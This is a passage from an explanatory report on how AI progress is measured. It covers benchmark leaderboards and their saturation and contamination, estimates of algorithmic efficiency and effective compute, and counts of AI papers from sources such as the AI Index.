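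A site with the old name launched in 2026. Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026) describes leaderboards that report several measures for each benchmark, such as a speech recogniser's accuracy and speed. The site accepts results from blog posts and code repositories as well as papers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, publishes another current collection, which anyone can download and reuse under an open licence.

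Automatic collection introduces its own errors. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) presents a leaderboard that a program compiles from research papers on graphs, which are data made up of linked items. Its developers warn that the program may put incompatible results in the same table, for instance when two papers used different test procedures, and that people also find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable. If incompatible results are charted together, the difference between them could look like sudden progress.

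They also found that authors often compare their new methods with weak versions of old ones. A common baseline in this field is the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network that ignores the links between items. For 57.3% of the papers that report results on a dataset called Cornell, the best perceptron score on record beats every more complex method in the paper. So a chart built from the claims in each new paper would overstate how much the newer methods add.

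### Ott and colleagues' map of 3,765 benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) used data from Papers With Code, which was still running at the time, to study how benchmarks come into and fall out of use. It covered every benchmark in computer vision and natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) that had at least one result. This came to 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. Earlier work had covered far fewer. The annual AI Index, for instance, followed a selection of benchmarks for each type of task.

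Most of these benchmarks are of little use to a forecaster. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time. To compare the shapes of the curves, Ott and colleagues needed benchmarks on which researchers had set at least five successive records over at least a year, and only 654, about 17% of the total, qualified. In language, the most popular 10% of datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and in vision the most popular 5% appeared in as many as the rest.

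The 654 benchmarks gave 1,079 curves, because researchers often score a benchmark in more than one way. A clustering program sorted the curves into groups by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a long halt | 378 | 35% |
| A long halt, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

More than half of the curves therefore combined a long flat stretch with a period of rapid change. A straight line fitted to either part would have given a bad forecast of the other. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress as measured by record benchmark scores "remains rather unpredictable". This is a serious problem for using single benchmarks as indicators, though those with the smoothest curves may still be useful.

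A flat curve is also ambiguous. Ott and colleagues point out that scores can stop rising because the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or the best systems have reached its ceiling. A fourth possibility is that nobody entered the newer results. In Eckersley and Nasser's table for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the best score is 96.53%, from February 2015. None of the entries over the next two years beats it, and nothing in the table shows why.

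Missing results were common even in Papers With Code. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues picked 20 random datasets and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365 of these papers and found that 14, or 3.8%, reported a record score. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would have reported record scores, but Papers With Code contained 95 of them, or roughly a third.

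This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 14 papers. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, so the coverage could be anywhere from a fifth to a little over half. Ott and colleagues considered the coverage good enough for studying overall patterns, and cited an earlier analysis in which most of the omitted papers had few citations. For a single benchmark, however, one missing record can make steady growth look like a halt followed by a burst.

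The study also found that researchers had begun to abandon many benchmarks. They created new ones rapidly from 2015 to 2018, but from 2019 many existing benchmarks had no new record or no new results at all. Delays in data entry probably explain some of the apparent decline at the end of the period. Ott and colleagues recommended that benchmark creators set up a leaderboard, preferably on Papers With Code. Creators who followed that advice and used Papers With Code lost their leaderboards three years later.

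### Saturation, contamination and faulty items

Even a perfectly maintained table loses its value when its benchmarks stop being useful. The most common cause is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. On a test with 500 questions, chance alone can move a score of 95% by about two points in either direction. With only five points left to gain, a real improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. Ott and colleagues add that further gains may come from tuning systems to the peculiarities of the test, which does not help them on other data.

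Many well-known benchmarks have now reached this stage. Epoch AI lists best scores of 95% on SimpleBench and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, both tests of reasoning, and 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best score on a mock version of a mathematics competition for American high-school students is 100%.

The most striking recent case is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems by Epoch AI. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best system solved two or three of its 50 problems, or about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article by the technology news outlet QbitAI. The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after releasing it.

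The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. If Tier 4 had errors at that rate, and each one caused the scorers to reject a correct answer, a flawless system could have scored only about 58% on the original test. This is an extreme assumption, since some errors would have been harmless, but it shows that a forecaster could not have safely extended the old series towards 100%. The corrections cannot account for most of the rise, though. Even if every correct answer from 2025 had been to one of the 43 remaining problems, the 2025 score on those problems would have been only about 6%.

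While faulty items lower the scores of good systems, contamination raises scores, sometimes by a lot. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer without working it out. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems of some kind, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of those on the test. It will get that fifth right, plus half of the remaining four-fifths, for a score of 60%. Nobody can tell from the score alone that memorisation added 10 points.

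SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had both defects. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) explains that each task is to fix an issue reported on GitHub, and that a public leaderboard ranks the systems teams submit. The reports and the programmers' fixes are public, so developers who train models on large amounts of code from the web can easily include them in the training data.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI and the news site The Decoder have described the findings. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In September 2026 Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed".

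The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed and where faulty tests are most likely. It corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A system that wrote a correct solution to every problem could therefore score as low as 84%. A system that scored well above that might have passed the faulty tests by luck, or by remembering solutions that they accept. A rising curve near the top of this benchmark could reflect either better programming or better recall.

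Developers usually respond to these problems by making a new benchmark, but each replacement starts a new series. The ImageNet contest provided eight yearly results before it ended, whereas FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in little more than one year. Two cases do not establish that benchmarks in general are becoming obsolete faster, although Ott and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect was most marked in recent years. If benchmarks are becoming obsolete faster, they will fail Gruetzemacher's requirement of sufficient historical data, and most often where progress is fastest.

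### Why there is no common unit

Each benchmark has a short life, and joining many of them into a longer record is difficult because their scores are not directly comparable, even when all of them are percentages. An accuracy of 60% is little better than guessing on a test with two equally common answers, but it is a substantial achievement on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. The highest achievable score also varies, because benchmarks differ in how many faulty items they contain. Ott and colleagues note that for most benchmarks nobody has worked out sensible values for either end of the scale.

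Scores on different benchmarks have little in common, even for a single model. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, got 88% on GPQA Diamond but only 5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Epoch AI. It also earned $4,432 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Averaging these figures would make no sense, and there is no obvious way to decide whether ten more points on GPQA Diamond would be a larger advance than another thousand dollars on Vending-Bench 2.

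Ott and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to put all their benchmarks on one map. Some metrics improve as they rise and others as they fall, and 87 metrics in the data seemed to do both, because contributors had entered them inconsistently. Once they had corrected the directions, they measured each new record by its share of the total improvement on that benchmark:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

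This puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1, so the relative improvements on any benchmark always add up to 1, whether its scores rose by 2 points or by 80. They therefore cannot be used to compare how far different fields have advanced. An advance's share of the total also shrinks as later results improve on it. In the ImageNet results in the table above, AlexNet's 2012 gain is 79% of all progress if the data end that year, and 36% if they end in 2017. Ott and colleagues were aware of such limits, and wrote that their analysis was mainly about the practice of benchmarking and less about gains in AI capability.

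The forum essay *General capability* makes a more general argument by contrasting two graphs of recent AI progress, one a shallow straight line and the other a steep upward curve. No theory of intelligence exists to determine which vertical axis is correct, as thermodynamics eventually did for temperature. The essay calls present measurements "numerical gestures toward, not readings of, whatever is really going on". The ImageNet example supports this, since changing the scale turned a slowdown into a slight acceleration. However, some comparisons hold on any scale. A system with a lower error rate than another on the same sound test is better at that test.

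The collections therefore remain good historical evidence about particular tasks. They show when programs began to recognise photographs more accurately, and by how much. Drawing a conclusion about AI as a whole requires deciding how much each task should count, as the 58 Atari metrics in the EFF notebook demonstrate. It also requires a benchmark for every ability that matters. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) observes that test scores worked less well once companies began to build agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Statistical methods such as the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) can now place results from different benchmarks on one scale, but forecasters in 2019 did not have them.

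Amodei and Hernandez could put Go, translation and image recognition on one chart because training compute has a common unit. The benchmark collections held far more information about what AI systems could do, but their results had no common unit, so nobody could plot them as a single trend.

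## How has progress in algorithms been measured?

Benchmark scores have no common unit, but researchers can measure algorithmic progress in units of compute. They choose a fixed level of performance, such as a certain accuracy on ImageNet, and measure how much compute each year's best method needs to reach it. If the best method of 2012 needs 100 units of compute and the best method of 2015 needs 25, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold, or doubled every 18 months.

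### Grace's six domains

An early attempt to compare progress in algorithms with progress in hardware came from Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She gathered whatever records she could find in six areas:

- Boolean satisfiability, in which a program looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Performance in recent competitions had improved by 5–15% a year.
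- Game playing. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year for three.
- Factoring. The largest number anyone had factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades.
- Physics simulation, where roughly half of the improvement came from hardware.
- Operations research, which deals with planning and scheduling. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a type of optimization in which certain quantities must be whole numbers, had doubled in speed each year.
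- Machine learning, where gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply, though some vision tasks had recently improved faster.

Most of these records show overall performance, which reflects both software and hardware. Grace estimated how much the hardware had contributed and attributed the rest to software. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. In chess, where the share was about half, better software would account for about 25 of the 50 Elo points gained each year.

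She warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. The physics and mixed integer programming results came from sources that had picked their examples after seeing the improvement, so she advised treating many of the figures as optimistic. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her main finding "with low confidence" and adds nothing more recent. Her data end in 2013, barely a year after AlexNet, and most of her domains don't involve training a model at all, so the data provide little evidence of how efficiently developers train neural networks.

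### Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet test

Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured training efficiency directly in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using AlexNet's performance as a fixed target. Danny Hernandez had also co-written the 2018 compute post. Their own copy of AlexNet reached 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, the share of pictures for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. They then trained newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the compute each one used until it matched that score.

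EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The table lists the networks that held the efficiency record and splits each gain into fewer passes through the data and fewer operations per pass.

| Network | Date | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
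| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

GoogLeNet needed more arithmetic than AlexNet for each pass through the training data, but it needed so many fewer passes that it used less arithmetic in total. EfficientNet reached the target accuracy after four passes, compared with AlexNet's 90.

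Hernandez and Brown give the doubling time as 16 months. Moore's law would have lowered the cost of the same training run 11-fold over those seven years, so algorithms improved faster than chips on this task.

The 44-fold figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet had almost finished learning after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the newer networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) fell during training. This hardly affected final accuracy, but it often made the measured efficiency two to four times higher because the networks learned more in the early passes.

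They also looked at a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of a network called ResNet-50, and found that efficiency had improved 10-fold, doubling every 17 months. The similar doubling time reassured them that the rate did not depend much on the target. However, the table in OpenAI's accompanying post lists 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days for the two networks compared, a ratio of 23. If those figures are right, efficiency at the harder target doubled about once a year.

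Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, but over shorter periods. Besides the 61-fold gain in translation over three years, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute a year later, and OpenAI's second Dota 2 system surpassed the first with 5 times less compute a few months later. Hernandez and Brown did not treat the Go and Dota gains as comparable with the progress of a whole field, because each came from one research group refining its own system.

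Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress because it starts counting only once some system has reached the target. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own advance in 2012, when it reached an accuracy that earlier methods could have matched only with far more compute, if at all. They guessed that scaling up DQN, which played Atari games, to play Go at AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

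### Statistical estimates for vision and language

In a 2022 Epoch AI study that also used ImageNet, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu objected that the result of the Hernandez-Brown method depends on the target accuracy. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the new algorithms seem to add little. If the target is hard, the old network might need an almost unlimited amount, and nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the choice of target could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

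Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to about a hundred vision systems, relating accuracy to compute, data and date rather than relying on a single threshold. They found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

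*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach on more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations tested how well each model predicted the text in two standard collections. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That halving time is equivalent to a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x. The paper also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

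Anson Ho, the lead author, has since described a serious weakness in this estimate in his 2026 survey, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The statistical model assigned every laboratory the same software quality at any given date, but some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and those laboratories may also have more compute. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the study, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower.

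Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found a rate near 3x a year in *The Price of Progress*, which measured the cost of running models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at models that anyone can download, whose prices competition should keep close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) remarks that this rate agrees well with the eight-month halving and with Amodei's guess of about 4x a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the 3x figure measures the cost of running models.

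### Higher estimates from recent models

Estimates published since late 2025 are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Ho, places models on a common capability scale built from many benchmarks and relates that score to training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and his co-authors used families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Algorithms alone therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by this factor every year:

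exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

This gives the estimate of about 6x a year. The range is wide, from 1x to 50x, mainly because k is so uncertain. The first two LLaMA families give 5x and 4x, but LLaMA 3.1 has a k of only 0.12 and gives 20x. A lower k means that compute does less for capability, so better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The authors could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed and were suspicious of its result, but they had no strong reason to discard it.

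The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match a level of capability falls once someone has reached it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will be able to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year. That figure comes from a December 2025 analysis by a MIRI researcher, who grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had each set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

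These lines are often based on only a few models, and their individual rates ranged from about 2x to an implausible 30,000x a year. Allowing for this, the researcher estimated catch-up progress at about 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

| What the researchers measured | Period | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7x | – |
| Image classification, statistical model | to 2022 | 2.5x | 1.4–8x |
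| Predicting text, statistical model | 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8–5.3x |
| Price of running a model, after adjustments | 2024–2025 | 3x | – |
| Combined benchmark score, most capable models | to 2025 | 6x | 1–50x |
| Catch-up on a benchmark average | 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–200x |

In 2026, Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress across all kinds of training combined was about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He said this guess could easily change.

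### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure how fast developers catch up with existing models, while others measure progress at the frontier. Catch-up is likely to be faster, because a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable and can often use the leading model as a teacher, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT using 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30-fold, but it was possible only because BERT already existed. Catch-up rates are useful for judging how soon many groups could train a model as good as today's best, but they are a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve.

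The estimates also use different tests. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, fell 1.7-fold a year for a low score and 31-fold a year for a high one. Benchmark scores may also exaggerate recent gains if developers tune their models to popular tests. The older language-model study measures text prediction, which is less exposed to this problem but further from what people want models to do.

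Reasoning training adds to the gap. Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to work through a problem at length before answering. The study that found 3x a year covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its data stop in 2023. The catch-up analysis includes reasoning models at their highest effort, which score higher partly by using more compute for each answer. The analysis counts only training compute, so these models' training looks more efficient than it would if the analysis counted both.

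It is also debatable how much of the gain comes from algorithms. AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers had mainly improved their training data. Patel and Han tested this with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a representative public training method and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for the newer methods.

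Together, the new data and methods produced a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap considerably. Even the combined yearly gain is only about half of 3x. Patel and Han's main explanation is that their models may have been too small to benefit from many of the innovations.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

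Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations responsible for the roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the language-model study implies. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the leading earlier design for language, gave a total gain of 21.7-fold. When they tested all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold.

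They then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 from the growth of compute among notable models, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
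|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7x |
| All other changes they tested, plus one estimate from the literature | 2.6x |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or smaller innovations outside the study might explain the gap.

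When a new design's advantage over the old one grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise even if nobody invents anything else. Suppose that the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. The measured advantage then grows by a factor of 2^(log₁₀ 4), or about 1.5, each year. Gundlach and his co-authors give a similar case in which a series of models gains 63% a year compared with LSTMs and nothing compared with ordinary Transformers. An efficiency rate therefore has no definite meaning until the researcher names the old method and the scale.

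The evidence for large gains that depend on scale is suggestive but not strong. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the fitted curves across several orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the LSTM's slope would change the total considerably, and better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Ho gives the argument "quite a bit of weight" but calls the extrapolation heroic. He doubts that either scale or better data alone can explain the high estimates, but both remain more plausible than a steady stream of new algorithms. At 10x a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to a millionfold gain, but the two designs do not look that different.

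### Effective compute

Gains in efficiency and growth in compute multiply. A developer with 10 times as much compute, and algorithms that need a third as much for the same result, can do what would once have taken 30 times as much. Researchers call this product effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

OpenAI compares it to adjusting money for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

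Hernandez and Brown extended the Amodei-Hernandez trendline to include gains in algorithmic efficiency. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 to get a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, since it applies a gain from image classification to systems that play Go. Because the two gains multiply, their doubling rates add. With compute doubling every 3.4 months and efficiency every 16, effective compute doubles every 2.8 months (1/(1/3.4 + 1/16)).

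The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for recent models grows about 5x a year. The table shows how much different rates of efficiency gain add to that growth.

| Efficiency gain a year | Effective compute a year | Doubling time | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (compute only) | 5x | 5.2 months | about 3,100x |
| 3x | 5 × 3 = 15x | 3.1 months | about 760,000x |
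| 6x | 5 × 6 = 30x | 2.4 months | about 24 million x |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a lower, deliberately conservative figure of 10x a year. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between these numbers, because the 1x to 50x range for efficiency implies that effective compute grows by anywhere from 5x to 250x a year.

A trendline that shows only compute leaves out a larger share of the growth in effective compute now than it did in 2018. By Hernandez and Brown's figures, compute supplied about 18 of the 23 doublings in effective compute from 2012 to 2018, or 80%. If efficiency had grown 3x a year, the rate for language models, compute's share would still have been about 70%. At the recent rates in the table, its share is 59% or 47%. The trendline captured most of the growth from 2012 to 2018 mainly because spending on compute was rising so quickly.

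Training compute can also level off while systems keep improving, and Ho observes that capabilities had recently risen without much growth in training compute. But forecasters can't assume that efficiency will improve at a fixed rate regardless of compute. If much of the measured gain comes from designs that work better at larger scale, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains in efficiency.

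## What do counts of papers and researchers measure?

Bibliometrics measures research by counting papers, authors and citations. It describes the people who do the research and how much they publish, whereas training compute and algorithmic efficiency describe individual models. A forecaster can count papers without knowing how anyone trained a model, and a single count can cover every branch of AI. But the totals depend on which papers the compilers count as AI research, and they grow far more slowly than training compute.

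### How to build a publication series

To build a publication series, researchers choose a database, decide which of its papers are about AI, merge duplicate records and count the remaining papers for each year.

A count of papers can include only those in the databases it uses. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compares countries' AI activity in its *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*. CAT's collection of papers merges six sources, including the commercial database Web of Science, the Chinese database CNKI, and arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. A count from Web of Science alone would miss any paper listed only in CNKI.

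Merging sources creates duplicates. A researcher may post a paper on arXiv in March, present it at a conference in July and publish a longer version in a journal the next year. Unless the compilers recognise the three records as one piece of work, they will count it three times, twice in the first year and once in the second.

The hardest step is deciding what counts as AI. A common method is to search for words or phrases chosen by experts. According to CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, lists of these terms are slow to develop and maintain and can become outdated. For example, a list from 2012 would not contain "large language model", so a forecaster who kept using it would miss much of the recent growth. CSET also groups papers by which ones cite one another, a method that depends less on vocabulary. Other researchers use the subject categories that authors choose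 for their papers.

A program called a classifier can also sort papers automatically. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) uses one for the AI Index, its annual collection of data on the field. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the program compares each paper's title, abstract and similar information with a catalogue of 15,000 computer science topics. It looks first for exact matches and then for words with related meanings. Finally, it discards topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader fields that the remaining topics belong to.

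The AI Index figures for 2024 show how much the definition affects the total:

| What is counted | Papers in 2024 |
|---|---|
| All AI papers in computer science | 257,890 |
| Those in journals | 124,000 |
| Those in repositories such as arXiv | 62,520 |
| Those from conferences | 62,030 |
| Those with the label "machine learning" | 195,890 |
| Those with the label "generative AI" | 34,210 |

Stanford HAI gives machine learning as the topic of 37% of AI research, but 195,890 of the 257,890 papers, or 76%, have that label. The figures differ because the classifier can give a paper several labels, and the 37% is machine learning's share of all the labels for the ten topics in the chart. Stanford HAI also puts journals at 62.8% of AI publications, but they are about 48% by the counts in its chart.

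### The AI Index

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford project. Its first report, in 2017, had four parts. "Volume of activity" covered papers, course enrolments, conference attendance and investment, while "technical performance" tracked benchmark scores. A part on derivative measures examined relations between the data series and combined papers, enrolments and investment into an index of how lively the field was. The last part compared AI systems with people on particular tasks.

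This design put activity and performance side by side without using either as a proxy for the other. The report has since expanded well beyond research. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, the ninth, has nine chapters, on subjects including medicine, education, policy and public opinion. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) keeps the idea of measuring liveliness and compares countries on their papers, citations, patents, private investment and other indicators.

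In the 2026 edition, the yearly number of AI papers rises from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. In 2024 the number grew by 6.3%, and AI papers made up 40.9% of all computer science papers in the database. Stanford HAI warns that these figures do not measure research quality and that the database is incomplete. The figures cover only English-language computer science papers, so they may omit much of the work that applies AI in other sciences. According to a summary of the same edition by the United Nations University (UNU), the number of AI-related papers in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025, and these papers now make up 5.8–8.8% of research output in those fields.

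The series has also changed sources. The AI Index (2024) used CSET data, which included papers in Chinese as well as English, and counted about 88,000 papers in 2010 and more than 240,000 in 2022. Since 2025, Stanford HAI has used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. HAI's 2026 figures imply about 243,000 papers for 2023, so a forecaster who joined the two series would find almost no growth between 2022 and 2023. Because the two series use different definitions, this result could appear even if the field had grown rapidly.

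Conference attendance is a rougher measure because many conferences have added online participation, which makes attending easier and exact numbers harder to establish. The main AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 attendees in 2025, including 26,000 at NeurIPS. Attendance at ICML, another large conference, jumped in 2021, when it was held online. Easier attendance probably explains the jump at least as much as growing interest does.

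The AI Index is more informative about where research takes place. In 2024 China produced 17.8% of AI papers, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%, but the database had no country for 39.3% of papers. If those papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share is about 29% and the United States' about 12%. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, but part of that decline may be due to missing data, because the share of papers with no known country jumped in the same year. Stanford HAI attributes the jump to changes in the database.

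### How fast the counts grow

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, estimated much faster growth. They took every paper posted on arXiv from 1992 to 2020 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, neural computing, and machine learning within statistics. These came to 143,000 papers, far fewer than the AI Index now counts in a single year. The number of papers per month doubled roughly every 23 months.

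The table compares this rate with others. The doubling times for the AI Index series are calculated from the first and last values of each series, assuming steady growth.

| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 AI Index | 2010–2022 | 8.3 years | 1.09x | 1.5x |
| AI papers, 2026 AI Index | 2013–2024 | 8.2 years | 1.09x | 1.5x |
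| AI patents granted, 2026 AI Index | 2010–2024 | 2.8 years | 1.29x | 3.5x |
| AI papers on arXiv, Krenn and colleagues | to 2020 | 23 months | 1.44x | 6.1x |
| Training compute, Amodei-Hernandez trendline | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 205,000x |

The two AI Index series grow at nearly the same rate despite their different sources, which suggests that the choice of database affects the growth rate less than it affects the total. The arXiv series doubles more than four times as fast. Part of the reason may be that AI researchers increasingly post their papers there. If they wrote 100,000 papers every year but posted 10% of them on arXiv at first and 40% some years later, the arXiv count would quadruple without any growth in the field. The arXiv categories may also follow machine learning more closely than the broad classifier does, and machine learning may actually have grown faster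 than the rest of AI. The published rates alone aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

Over a longer period, the growth looks slower still. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) found that the output of papers and patents doubles every ten years, while computing resources double every two. Computing resources therefore doubled five times, a 32-fold increase, in the time it took the output of papers and patents to double once.

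The gap between any paper count and the trendline is much wider. One reason is that papers take human labour, and compute can grow faster than the number of researchers, as Hernandez pointed out.

A publication series counts papers across a whole field, while the trendline tracks the compute used in the field's largest training runs. AlphaGo Zero used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, but each counts as one paper. The number of papers can therefore grow without larger training runs, and vice versa.

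There is also no stable conversion between paper counts and training compute. If papers double every 23 months, one doubling corresponds to about 7 doublings on the compute trendline, but if they double every 8.2 years, it corresponds to about 29. A forecaster who knew next year's exact paper count would learn very little from it about next year's largest training run, and vice versa.

### What the counts capture and what they miss

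Publication counts are a reasonable measure of how much effort goes into open research, how widely it has spread and where people do it. They also have a long history, which is one of Gruetzemacher's requirements for a technology indicator. But they fail his requirement that an indicator measure how well the technology does its job. Ten thousand papers on translation would show that many people are working on it, but not how much translation programs are improving.

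A count gives the paper that introduced the Transformer the same weight as a minor variation on an old method. The usual correction is to count citations. The United States had 7.3% of AI papers in 2024 but 12.6% of the citations to them. Among the 100 most-cited papers of that year, 46 had at least one American author and 41 had at least one Chinese author.

But citations take time to accumulate. They can confirm that a paper was important, though seldom in time for a forecast. Stanford HAI notes that its list of the top 100 may change as citations accumulate. The delay can also distort comparisons between countries. American patents account for over half of the citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, although the United States received only 12.1% of the grants in 2024. Its share was 42.8% in 2015, and those older patents have had much longer to attract citations, so some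 of the American lead may reflect the patents' age rather than their quality.

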